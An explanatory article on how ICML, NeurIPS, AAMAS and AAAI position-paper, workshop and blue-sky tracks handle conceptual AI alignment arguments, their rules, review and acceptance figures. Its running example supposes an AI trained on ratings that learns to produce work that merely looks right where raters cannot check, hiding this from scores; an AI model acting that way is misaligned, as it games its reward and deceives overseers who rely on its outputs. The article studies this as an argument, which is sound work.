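# Position-paper tracks, safety workshops and blue-sky tracks as outlets for conceptual arguments about AI alignment

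## What are these outlets, and why do conceptual arguments need one?

Position-paper tracks, safety workshops and blue-sky tracks are parts of artificial intelligence conferences that accept papers based on argument, while the other parts mostly publish experiments and theorems. These outlets matter to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because much of that research is about systems nobody has built yet and so often relies on arguments instead of measurements.

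Two leading machine learning conferences now run tracks for position papers, which argue for what people should do or believe and don't have to report a new result. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened its track in 2024, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) followed in 2025. Workshops are one-day meetings attached to a conference, and some are about AI safety. Blue-sky tracks take short papers that propose a long-range idea or problem without finished results.

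### How a conference publishes a paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, while many other fields use journals. An accepted paper gets a place in the programme and counts as a finished publication. Most papers go through the main track, which publishes original research and judges it chiefly on new results.

The submission process for ICML 2026 is typical. Its call for papers set a deadline of January 28 and a limit of eight pages, plus unlimited references and appendices. Authors submitted through OpenReview, the website that ICML and NeurIPS both use to handle submissions. Review is double-blind, meaning that the paper carries no names and the authors never learn who reviewed it. Organisers can also reject a paper before review, which is called desk rejection. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) warns that it may desk-reject papers that reveal their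 authors, exceed the page limit or duplicate a submission elsewhere.

The reviewers are largely people who have submitted papers themselves, since ICML requires nearly every main-track paper to supply one author as a reviewer. An area chair, who is a senior reviewer, oversees each paper's reviews, and ICML tells area chairs to secure at least three good-quality reviews per paper. In 2026 those reviews were due on March 12. Authors then had about two weeks to respond, and the reviewers discussed the paper with the area chair. The area chair then wrote a meta-review, a short judgement that weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Authors heard the result on April 30, about thirteen weeks after the submission deadline.

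Accepted papers appear in the proceedings, the conference's official volume, and receive one of three presentation ranks. An oral is a talk and the most selective rank, a spotlight is a poster that the organisers single out, and most papers get a plain poster. ICML made attendance optional in 2026 but kept the ranks, so a paper can now receive the equivalent of an oral without anyone giving a talk. NeurIPS still expects someone to attend and reserves the right to revoke an acceptance if nobody does.

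Both conferences publish the reviews of accepted papers, along with the authors' replies, so outsiders can read what reviewers objected to in a particular argument. If a paper is rejected, its authors may choose to release the reviews and replies.

A paper published in the proceedings is archival, meaning it counts as the final version of record. ICML does not accept a paper that is substantially the same as one already published, but makes an exception for work shown at workshops without proceedings. NeurIPS also lets authors submit the same work to a non-archival workshop. Most workshops are non-archival so that authors can present half-finished work, collect objections, and still publish the full paper later.

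### Conceptual, worst-case and speculative arguments

A conceptual argument relies on reasoning, definitions and existing evidence, without a new experiment or theorem. Such arguments also appear outside alignment. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for causal inference, the study of what causes what, and that researchers do not need a special framework for it. A NeurIPS guide to its tracks (2026) treats their paper as a model position paper because it mainly contributes a stance on how to frame the problem, not an algorithm.

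One example from alignment illustrates both kinds of argument that cause trouble with reviewers. Suppose people score a system's answers, and a developer uses those scores to train the system to make highly scored answers more likely. The developer wants good work, but the training procedure uses only the scores.

While raters can check the work, a system that seeks good ratings and one that seeks good work give much the same answers and earn much the same scores, because wrong answers score poorly. On harder tasks, the system may write a program too long for any rater to read, or a proof that no rater can follow, and work that merely looks right may score as well as work that is right. A system that had learned to seek good ratings, unlike one that had learned to seek good work, would then stop doing the work properly wherever it was easier to make it look right, and the scores would not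 reveal the change.

An author can make a weaker or stronger claim about this story. In a worst-case argument, the author claims only that nothing observed rules it out. Both systems would behave well on tasks that raters can check, so a long record of good behaviour on those tasks cannot tell them apart. The author concludes that a safety plan must not assume the failure is absent, and can reach this conclusion without a view on how likely the failure is.

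A speculative argument makes a prediction, for example that more capable systems trained on ratings will probably learn to seek ratings. This prediction needs extra premises. An author might argue that raters make mistakes even on easy tasks, that a system gets slightly higher ratings by exploiting those mistakes than by working honestly, and that a more capable system will find more of them. Each premise is open to dispute, and evidence can make it more or less believable.

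The two versions call for different replies. Defeating the worst-case argument requires an observation that a ratings-seeking system could not have produced, such as the result of a reliable method for reading a system's aims from its internal workings. More good answers on checkable tasks would not be enough. Anything that shifts the odds is relevant to the speculative argument, including experiments on present systems, though someone then has to argue that the results carry over to future ones.

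Worst-case arguments are too easy to make, because many possible failures are compatible with all we know. No developer can guard against all of them, so the author has to explain why this one deserves the effort, which tends to require an estimate of how likely it is. A speculative argument reaches a stronger conclusion, but it depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check. Papers often shift between the two kinds of argument, and a reviewer who mistakes a worst-case argument for a forecast will ask for evidence that it was never meant to need.

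### Why the main track fits them badly

ICML requires all claims in 2026 main-track papers to be "supported by reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis." The ratings argument includes no experiment, and calling it theoretical analysis would be a stretch, because ICML's main-track review form is designed for proofs and experiments. On it, ICML asks whether proofs are correct and experiments well designed, and gives weak evaluation as an example of a reason to reject.

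An author could try to turn the argument into a theorem. The main track welcomes impossibility results, and NeurIPS cites as an example a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that several fairness criteria for risk scores cannot all hold at once. But the provable part of the ratings argument is close to trivial. If two systems give identical answers on every task that raters can check, then ratings on those tasks cannot distinguish them. People disagree about whether real systems turn out that way and what developers should do in the meantime, and a theorem would not resolve either question. An experiment with deliberately weak raters would have a similar limit, since extending its results to future systems would still require an argument.

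NeurIPS widened its main track somewhat in 2026. Authors now choose a contribution type, and one type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. It may suit some conceptual work, but both published examples introduced a method and tested it on data. The 2017 paper on capsule networks tested a new neural network design on images of handwritten digits, and the other tested a statistical method on large datasets. NeurIPS describes the type in its handbook as an idea "with preliminary results", which suggests that a paper can have incomplete evidence but needs more than an argument. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs in the handbook that not every paper requires extensive computational experiments.

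ICML's organisers wrote in the 2024 call that they were opening a separate track because many important contributions discuss a trend or advocate a viewpoint, and so "do not fit the typical mold of a traditional conference research paper". In *ICML 2024*, their announcement of the call, that year's programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, added that many of the most important discussions in machine learning were taking place outside technical papers. They wanted to bring those discussions into the conference and have them reviewed.

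The suggested topics covered alignment from the start. The 2024 list included the concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities). ICML's 2026 list no longer has that item. The list is open-ended, so papers on alignment are still eligible, but the call no longer explicitly invites them.

ICML's reason for founding its position-paper track also doesn't cover all conceptual work. ICML created the track for people who advocate something, and its current call describes a position paper as an argument about what should be done. The worst-case version of the ratings argument fits that description almost as it stands, because its conclusion is already a requirement for safety plans. The speculative version ends in a prediction, so its author has to add a recommendation. A paper that only clarified what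 "seeking good ratings" means would be respectable conceptual work, but it would fit poorly because it wouldn't recommend anything.

NeurIPS added a position paper track a year later. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, presented the new track as following ICML's and asked what the field was getting right and wrong. By 2026 NeurIPS was more explicit about method, listing "arguments from reasoning" among the forms of support it accepts. It also said that it wanted perspectives that would otherwise have no place in its proceedings. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, authors cannot move a paper between tracks after submission, and a paper submitted to the wrong track risks desk rejection.

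### The three outlets

A position-paper track is the outlet most like a conference's main track. The papers are the same length, the review is double-blind, and accepted papers enter the same proceedings. In 2024, ICML promised to select position papers for oral and poster presentations in the same proportion as regular papers. An author could submit the ratings argument there as a claim about practice, for instance that developers should not rely on human ratings for work that humans cannot check.

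ICML describes its workshops as an informal forum, as it did in 2024, and wants their topics to lean more towards new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. The conference selects the workshops, and their organisers write their own calls for papers and choose which papers to accept. Review is also quicker, with ICML's suggested timetable for 2026 leaving three weeks between paper submission and decisions.

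There is therefore no single safety workshop with a founding date. Organisers have to compete for a place each time, and ICML advises them that a first or second edition stands a better chance than a long-running series. ICML also gives "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too broad to set a proposal apart, so organisers have an incentive to choose a narrower one. As a result, authors cannot count on finding the same workshop a year later.

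Lengths vary for the same reason, but short papers are commonly four pages and long ones eight or nine. AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on academic publishing, allows four and nine, and a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence set limits of four and eight in its *call for papers*. Both are non-archival. A workshop closer to safety covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. It is also non-archival, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason it welcomes work at any stage. The ratings argument could go to a workshop like these as a sketch with gaps.

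Two other conferences run blue-sky tracks. The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) covers software agents and how they interact. AAMAS's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* for 2027 offers authors four pages in the proceedings and a talk, and exempts them from the "result-oriented standards" of its main track. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs its track for established researchers. AAAI (2025) asks them to propose a talk, attach a CV and submit a signed paper of two to six pages. At either conference, the ratings argument would work best as a research problem about how to train a system well on work that nobody can check.

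| Outlet | Host conferences | First year | Usual length, without references | Archival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-paper track | ICML, NeurIPS | ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 | 8 pages (ICML), 9 pages (NeurIPS) | Yes |
| Safety workshop | ICML, NeurIPS and others | No common date; organisers apply anew each time | Often 4 pages (short) or 8 to 9 (long) | Usually not |
| Blue-sky track | AAMAS, AAAI | AAAI 2025 or earlier; AAMAS's current call is for 2027 | 4 pages (AAMAS), 2 to 6 pages (AAAI) | Yes |

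Whether an outlet is archival, shown in the last column, affects the order in which an author can use the outlets. Someone who tries out the ratings argument at a non-archival workshop can still send the full version to ICML's position track the following January. But a four-page blue-sky paper at AAMAS is already a publication, so ICML would expect the longer paper to differ substantially from it.

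## What do the rules ask of an argument?

Position-paper tracks are too new for reviewers to agree on what makes a good paper, so the wording of each year's call for papers matters a good deal. In the call, the organisers define a position paper, list what reviewers should look for and explain which papers they will reject. ICML has issued three of these calls and NeurIPS two. ICML posted the first on December 20, 2023, six weeks before the deadline. NeurIPS took most of its 2025 text from ICML's 2025 call, and the two conferences' rules did not diverge until 2026, when each tightened them in a different way.

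| | ICML 2024 | ICML 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Main test | Compelling perspective that deserves more exposure | Compelling position that deserves more exposure | As ICML 2025 | As ICML 2025 | Novel and rigorous contribution to a current debate |
| Support | Reasoning, and evidence where appropriate | As 2024 | As ICML 2024 | As 2024, but for "all claims" | Many methods, including arguments from reasoning; technical research behind claims about ML systems |
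| Section on opposing views | No rule | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Call to action | One example of a position | One example of a position | One example of a position | A criterion | No rule |
| Extra test of the position | None | None | None | Non-obvious, falsifiable, defendable | Fits in under three sentences |
| AI safety among suggested topics | Yes | No | No | No | No topic list |

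### Reasoning, and evidence "where appropriate"

In 2024 ICML gave reviewers six criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, clear writing, and attention to relevant literature and events. Reviewers mainly had to judge whether the perspective was compelling enough to deserve wider exposure, and they didn't have to agree with it.

ICML asked for arguments to be supported by clear reasoning "and evidence where appropriate", but never explained when evidence is appropriate. It has kept the phrase in every call since, and NeurIPS used it in 2025. The ambiguity is awkward for alignment papers, because an author and a reviewer can reasonably disagree about whether an argument needs evidence. For example, a paper might argue that a system trained on human ratings may learn to seek good ratings instead of good work. Its author can say that no experiment on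 today's systems settles how a much more capable one will behave. A reviewer can reply that the claim is about what training does to a system, which researchers already study by experiment.

ICML's first review form for position papers (2024) tended to favour authors. ICML asked reviewers whether the position had good support from "reasoning and/or evidence", so reasoning alone could be enough, and told them not to comment on whether they agreed. ICML also wrote a separate scoring scale for position papers. To earn the top score of 10, a main-track paper needed exceptionally strong evaluation and reproducibility, while a position paper needed an outstanding and exceptionally clear argument about an urgent issue. The typical weakness listed for a borderline paper was limited evaluation in the main track, and unclear reasoning or limited support for the claims in the position track.

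In 2024, ICML also reserved scores of 8 and 9 for arguments about important issues that were not yet widely discussed. A solid argument about a familiar but unresolved issue earned a 7, which was still an "accept", so a strong paper on a well-known alignment worry had no obvious way to score higher. By 2026, ICML had cut the scale to six points and removed the descriptions from the position form, leaving only labels such as "accept" and "borderline reject". Reviewers now have less guidance on what separates a good argument from an excellent one.

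### What counts as a position

In its second call, ICML first defined a position paper as an argument about what should be done. Such papers usually have a wider scope than any single area of machine learning. Authors could argue for or against a research direction, but not for a particular algorithm or solution. ICML added that controversial topics were welcome.

A position paper's title had to state the position. ICML illustrated this with two joke titles, "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning", which states a position, and "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning", which does not. By the same standard, "Developers Should Not Rely on Ratings of Work That Raters Cannot Check" would pass, but "Ratings-Seeking in Advanced AI" would fail. Authors also had to state the position in the abstract and again, in bold type, in the introduction. In 2026 ICML turned the rules on the abstract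 and the bold type into tips. NeurIPS still has all three rules. Its FAQ told authors that they did not need to put the word "Position" in the title (NeurIPS, 2025).

Organisers have enforced these rules. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported desk-rejecting papers whose argument they had trouble understanding or whose title did not address it. They also rejected what they called semi-technical papers, in which authors urged the community to adopt their own method and cited benchmark results as evidence, because that kind of conclusion belonged on another track.

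The calls are much looser about subject matter. ICML's 2024 item on AI safety also covered AI ethics. A year later, ICML removed that item and added others on the ethics of doing research and of deploying systems, but none on safety. It also removed items on research priorities and on the limits of language models.

Both later lists are open-ended, so the omission is not a ban. They also include the regulation of machine learning, with licensing, evaluation and monitoring after deployment as examples, and much safety work fits under that topic. In its first call, NeurIPS also asked how people could use the field's work for destructive ends in government or the military, and which open problems deserved more attention. NeurIPS dropped its topic list in 2026.

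### Answering opponents

In 2024, ICML's six criteria did not require a position paper to mention opposing views. Since 2025, every ICML position paper has needed an "Alternative Views" section that describes and answers at least one opposing position that isn't a strawman. Two days before the 2025 deadline, ICML clarified that this section must be in the main body, so it counts toward the eight-page limit.

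The rule suits conceptual arguments because they cannot be checked against a control group, as an experimental result can, and the closest substitute is a serious opponent. The ratings argument has several such opponents. Some expect a system that behaves well on work raters can check to keep behaving well on work they cannot. Others expect AI assistants to help raters check harder and harder work. Still others grant that the failure is possible but think it too remote to plan around.

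A worst-case argument is hard to defend against opponents who think the failure is too unlikely to matter, because they already grant that it is possible. A reply to them has to address how likely the failure is or how much harm it would do. So the rule tends to push a worst-case paper towards a forecast, even though ICML doesn't ask for one.

NeurIPS copied the clause in 2025 but added "if appropriate", which made the section optional. In 2026 it encouraged authors to include the section but again did not require it. It does expect every paper to invite discussion and refutation, because the track aims at pluralism. An author could do this by answering objections as they arise, or by stating the premises plainly enough that a critic can see which one to dispute.

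### Falsifiable positions and calls to action

In 2026, ICML went further and wrote that a position "must be non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives" to count as a proper scientific contribution.

A claim is usually called falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A position is a recommendation, which no observation can contradict, so on a strict reading even ICML's own model title, "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning", would fail the test. However, an observation can contradict the factual premises behind a recommendation, such as the premise that raters make mistakes that a system could learn to exploit. ICML does not spell out what it means, but presumably a position must depend on premises that could turn out to be false. Speculative arguments meet that requirement, because future systems may behave differently from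 the forecast. It is less clear whether worst-case arguments do.

In alignment, the word "non-obvious" excludes truisms, such as that AI systems ought to be safe. It also means that a paper making the ratings argument needs more than the argument's near-trivial provable core. The paper's contribution has to be its recommendation for what developers should do about that result.

The sentence about falsifiability appears in the introduction to ICML's call, but not in the eight numbered criteria or the review form. On the form, reviewers score support, significance, discussion potential, clarity of argument and related work. They also record whether the paper states a position, states it in the title and includes the Alternative Views section. Reviewers can still complain under "strengths and weaknesses" that a position is unfalsifiable, citing the call, but nothing on the form prompts them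 to.

One of the eight criteria, a call to action, is new. By the end of the paper, readers should know which steps would bring about the desired outcome and who should take them. Earlier calls for papers listed a call to action only as one example of a position, alongside a value statement or a policy proposal. Concluding that developers should be careful would no longer be enough for the ratings argument. The author might instead propose that developers record which training tasks the raters could actually check, and that outside evaluators test the system separately on the rest. However, ICML encourages but does not require a separate section for the call to action, and reviewers do not score it.

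ICML's 2026 call also requires authors to show that their position is important, whereas the 2024 and 2025 calls asked them to show that their topic was. An author writing about AI risk therefore can no longer rely on the size of the risk to establish the paper's significance, and has to explain what would change if people accepted its recommendation. ICML now also expects evidence and reasoning for "all claims", where earlier calls said just "claims". It discourages both nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion and technical papers with only a minor persuasive element, so adding experiments does not make up for a thin argument.

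### From discussion to quality of argument at NeurIPS

NeurIPS ran its first position track mainly as a forum. "We are not evaluating experiments", the organisers wrote in *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), and said they wanted open discussion of the points that papers raised. Engelhardt and Gorman acknowledged that the criteria were more subjective than the community was used to. After the decisions were out, NeurIPS (2025) concluded that it had to give much clearer guidance, with examples, on what to submit and what reviewers should expect. It also disclosed that some papers of high technical merit were not selected because the specialist knowledge they required might have limited the discussion.

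In March 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that the chairs would give more weight to how well authors argued their positions, and would not look just at how likely a position was to create discussion. This is a sensible correction, since a provocative bad argument can start as much discussion as a good one. Authors also had to argue that their topic was worth discussing now, instead of assuming that everyone already agreed it was.

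Under the new call's four criteria, a paper should take a clear position that can be summarised in fewer than three sentences, convince its intended readers that the topic is of current interest, argue well, and invite refutation. NeurIPS accepts "arguments from reasoning" alongside experiments and analysis of the literature, doesn't rank these methods, and admits methods from other disciplines without restriction. *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track* (Lu, Rügamer and Lazar, 2026) sought area chairs from a diverse range of disciplines to judge submissions.

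Two clauses limit this freedom in ways that matter for alignment. The first requires authors to ground claims about machine learning systems in "appropriate technical research". NeurIPS does not require that research to be their own, so someone making the ratings argument could cite published experiments in which systems learned to exploit their raters' mistakes. It is less clear how the clause applies to systems that nobody has built. On a strict reading, an author could say almost nothing about them, because there is no research on them to cite. On a looser reading, the author could ground the premises in research on present systems and then argue that the results carry over. The looser reading fits the rest of the call better, since NeurIPS would have little reason to accept arguments based on reasoning if authors could claim only what experiments had already shown.

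NeurIPS also warns that the urgency or importance of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument in its favour". Authors who write about catastrophic risk often reason that even a small chance of an enormous harm deserves attention. They can still argue this way, because the size of a harm is a legitimate premise in an argument about what to do, but it doesn't excuse gaps elsewhere in the argument, such as claiming that the harm could happen without saying why.

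In other respects the new call is better suited to technical alignment arguments. Many people perceived a bias against technical topics in 2025, and NeurIPS now welcomes papers that interest only a specialised sub-community. Its examples of possible positions include "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" (large language models) alongside "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society". Alignment researchers can now submit a paper that matters to a few hundred of their colleagues without claiming that it matters to everyone at the conference.

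NeurIPS also asks for novelty in its new call, which may hurt some alignment papers. Under ICML's main test, an old argument could qualify if it deserved more exposure than it had received. NeurIPS wants "novel or deeper perspectives", so an author who brings a familiar argument from outside the conference has to add something to it. The call explicitly lists literature reviews as unsuitable. Authors must also explain in at most 250 words why the paper belongs on the position track rather than another. People must write most of the text.

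### Concept & Feasibility, the main track's alternative

Authors have to rule out the other tracks, so they need to know what the NeurIPS main track would accept. Its closest match for a conceptual paper is still the "Concept & Feasibility" type, for ideas too large to validate in one paper. Reviewers use the same form for every main-track paper but interpret the criteria according to the type the authors chose, which nobody can change after submission.

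In its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS asks for claims that are "rigorously grounded through some combination of empirical, analytical, and conceptual arguments." Authors may present an idea that goes beyond what they can validate, but they must still support it strongly. NeurIPS contrasts this with workshop papers, where support may be partial.

The NeurIPS guidance on significance makes it hard to read "some combination" as allowing a paper with no experiments, though the phrase by itself would allow one. NeurIPS writes that the promise of a paper of this type should go well beyond "the specific evaluations included in the submission", and that authors should choose these evaluations to indicate the wider significance of the idea. NeurIPS therefore assumes that the paper will include evaluations, which in machine learning are normally tests of a method or system.

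The capsule-network paper, as NeurIPS describes it, did not try to explore everything its design could do, and compared the design's promise with that of an earlier kind of network at a similar stage. NeurIPS excused the paper from wide testing, but not from all testing. In return, reviewers apply a high bar for both significance and originality.

Two other main-track paper types may suit someone who has no experiment. For one of them, Theory, NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a lack of experiments, and counts a new mathematical framework or definition as a significant contribution. A Theory paper based on the ratings argument could formally define what it means for a system to seek good ratings, provided that the mathematics was rigorous and contributed to the argument.

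Papers of the Negative Results type must have a surprising result but do not have to offer a remedy, which makes the type attractive for worst-case arguments. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups of data with a straight line, cannot follow a curved boundary. Such a proof would be rigorous and important, but it would fall short on originality because readers either know the result or would not be surprised by it. The part of the ratings argument that can be proved would fall short for the same reason.

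### Arguments about future systems under the 2026 rules

None of the five calls requires a new experiment for acceptance. An author may argue from reasoning and published work alone, discuss systems that do not exist yet, and reach a conclusion that the reviewers disagree with. The 2026 texts differ in their other requirements, and some alignment arguments fit one conference better than the other.

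A worst-case argument suits NeurIPS better than ICML. NeurIPS requires technical research behind the premises and an argument open to refutation, but the author does not have to show that the position is falsifiable. At ICML, the author would have to find an observation that could count against the position, answer a credible opponent and propose steps for particular people to take. Those demands are reasonable for advice to developers but harder to meet in a paper meant only to show that a popular safety plan has a flaw.

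Both conferences leave room for speculative arguments that end in a recommendation. In "Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks", one of NeurIPS's three model position papers, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues make a prediction about graph learning, which is machine learning on networks of connected items. They support it with an analysis of existing benchmarks and call for a fundamental rethink of how the field evaluates its methods. Their forecast concerns a research field rather than the behaviour of future AI, but an alignment author could build a paper the same way, with a forecast, evidence about present systems and a proposal. At NeurIPS, the step from present to future systems would need a separate, rigorous argument, however alarming the forecast.

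Purely definitional work fits neither position track well, and NeurIPS would send some of it elsewhere. It says a 2011 paper defining individual fairness would fit its Evaluations & Datasets track because the main contribution was a new fairness metric. A definition of ratings-seeking that nobody can measure or express mathematically would not qualify for that track or for Theory. Its author could still turn it into a position by arguing that researchers should adopt the definition and change their evaluations to match, since a recommendation about how to conduct and evaluate research counts as a position under ICML's 2026 review form.

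## How are position papers chosen, and how many get in?

In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 40 position papers, about 8% of those it considered, while its main track accepted roughly a quarter of submissions. Most of that gap came from a decision to feature only a few position papers, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the submitted arguments. ICML accepted almost twice as many position papers that year, but its published figures don't include the number it rejected.

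### The NeurIPS pilot

Submissions to the new track had closed by May 22, 2025, with 657 papers. The chairs and their assistants screened all of them without AI tools, sometimes with three people reading the same paper, and checked every proposed rejection a second time. Engelhardt and Gorman reported 140 desk rejections, or 21%. They apologised for sending authors only a few notes of explanation, and after "pretty intense" internal debate they let a few of the rejected papers through to review.

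Of the 657 papers submitted to the position track, 496 remained after withdrawals and desk rejections. The track accepted 40, which is 8% of the remaining papers and 6% of all submissions. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or 24.5%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 120 of the 496.

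NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that each track had its own chairs, programme committee and criteria, which is why the position-paper chairs could depart so far from the main track. They wanted to give each accepted author new presentation formats and tailored advice on communicating the paper's message, hoping to start a public discussion. NeurIPS said that this limited how many papers it could accept, and that some papers with high scores were rejected.

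A rejection from the pilot is therefore weak evidence against an argument. An alignment paper could have convinced all its reviewers and still been rejected in favor of one that more people at the conference could discuss. After complaints about exclusivity and a narrow range of viewpoints, the chairs stood by their choice for 2025 but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept a larger share of submissions.

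### Missing reviewers and no rebuttals

The chairs wanted at least three reviews for every paper, but around 35% of reviewers did not respond, according to NeurIPS. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers, and decisions came out late. They blamed the delay on the unfamiliar format, uncertainty about what reviewers should do, and their own failure to plan for so many absences. When they realized decisions would be late, they emailed authors to suggest preparing their papers for other conferences while they waited. Some authors still missed those conferences' deadlines.

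NeurIPS also dropped the rebuttal, the authors' written reply to their reviewers. It cited the track's short timetable and research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors instead filled in a survey, which included a question about how they would change the paper in response to the reviews. Authors who suspected a reviewer of misconduct could ask for adjudication, a separate procedure that the chairs did not intend as a way to change scores.

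Authors could object through the survey, which area chairs could read before making their recommendations. But authors couldn't discuss possible changes with the reviewers, and many found this frustrating. This restriction is probably worse for conceptual papers than for experimental ones. A reviewer might mistake a worst-case argument for a forecast, which the author could clear up in two sentences. Under the pilot's rules, the author could explain the mistake to the area chair but couldn't ask the reviewer to reconsider.

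The adjudication process had mixed results. NeurIPS called it noisy, though it helped to expose some cases of misconduct.

Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics. The chairs attributed part of the imbalance to their desk rejections of semi-technical papers, but acknowledged that the reviewers' range of expertise may have been too narrow. They have given no acceptance rates by topic, so the complaint is hard to check. Any such bias would have hurt a paper on, say, whether interpretability can reveal a system's aims more than one on how governments should regulate AI.

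### What NeurIPS changed for 2026

In 2026 the position track began recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should bring in more technical expertise, and it prevents one person from getting a full load of papers from two tracks at once. ICML, by contrast, started in 2024 by sending position papers only to reviewers who had explicitly volunteered for them. Volunteers are presumably fairly open to papers without experiments, while reviewers from the broader shared pool may not be.

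NeurIPS also began to penalise reviewers who do not submit their position-track reviews on time. It may withhold the reviews of their own papers, even if those papers are in the main track.

Lu and colleagues asked for volunteers to serve as area chairs. They suggested that applicants have two years of experience as a reviewer or area chair at a major conference and eight to ten peer-reviewed publications, three to five of them as last author, which in this field usually means the supervisor. They told people who fell short to apply anyway. Still, the guidelines favour people with university careers over independent researchers, who do a fair amount of the conceptual work on alignment.

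Authors could again discuss their papers with reviewers. Under the NeurIPS timetable, reviews came out on July 22, the discussion ran from July 27 to August 3, and reviewers then had another week to talk with the area chair. Decisions were due on September 24, twenty weeks after the submission deadline.

The new chairs also promised to make acceptance standards and rates more consistent with those of the other tracks "wherever feasible", but they did not set a target rate. If they follow through, a good position paper should no longer be rejected because the organisers have room for only 40.

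### ICML's figures

ICML said in its 2024 call that it expected to accept position papers and main-track papers at similar rates. ICML (2024) reported 75 position papers in that year's fact sheet, and ICML (2025) reported 73. Neither fact sheet gives the number of position papers submitted, so the track's acceptance rate can't be calculated from them. If it matched the main track's 27%, ICML received about 270 position-paper submissions each year.

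The 2026 fact sheet from ICML (2026) has no separate figure for position papers. The official list of accepted position papers, which ICML (2026) published with their abstracts, has roughly 200 entries, an estimate based on its length that could be off by a few dozen. Even so, the track seems to have more than doubled in a year. Main-track submissions also doubled, from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 in 2026.

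| Track and year | Position papers submitted | Position papers accepted | Position acceptance rate | Main track accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Not reported | 75 | Unknown | Over 2,600 (27.5%) |
| ICML 2025 | Not reported | 73 | Unknown | 3,260 (27%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 657 | 40 | 8% of 496 considered | 5,290 (24.5%) |
| ICML 2026 | Not reported | Roughly 200 (estimate) | Unknown | 6,552 (27%) |

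### AI-written papers in 2026

NeurIPS received 969 position papers in 2026, 47% more than the year before. The track's rules allow authors to use AI in the research behind a paper. People must write the paper, though, and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

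ICML lets authors use AI to help with writing or research, provided that they take responsibility for everything in the paper. It could therefore review a paper that NeurIPS would reject without review.

The NeurIPS chairs used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check compliance. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123 (12.7%).

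Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. A paper of 6,000 words has about 20 windows, so it scores 90% if Pangram flags 18 of them. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, but AI may not have written every word.

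With these default windows, 28.2% of the position papers scored 100%. The chairs ran the same test on a sample of submissions to the Evaluations & Datasets track, which covers datasets and ways of testing systems, and only 2.1% scored 100%. To check for false alarms, they also scored 159 papers from the 2022 conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which publishes work similar in style to position papers. Those papers predate ChatGPT, and none reached 50%.

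| Submissions | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

A short AI-written passage can get a whole 300-word window flagged, so the chairs reran Pangram on the position papers with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%.

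That drop doesn't clear the authors, because Pangram also misses more AI-generated text in short passages. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers from scratch. With default windows all ten scored 100%, but with 100-word windows none did, and three scored below 90%. So the smaller windows protect honest authors but let some fully generated papers through.

### Whom the chairs rejected

The chairs based their decisions on the 100-word windows. They rejected 77 papers solely for scoring 90% or more. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had an author who was suspect for other reasons, such as a second desk-rejected paper or several solo submissions. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing.

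The 123 papers between 80% and 90% without such complications could appeal. By June 15, their authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before any AI use, just after the heaviest AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

Pangram's reported false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it mistakes for AI text, is below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in the whole track. Unfair flags are more likely for authors who wrote their own argument and then had AI polish or translate it. To test for this, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 rework it in a dozen ways. They reported that Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses and no passage in which AI had written 20% or less.

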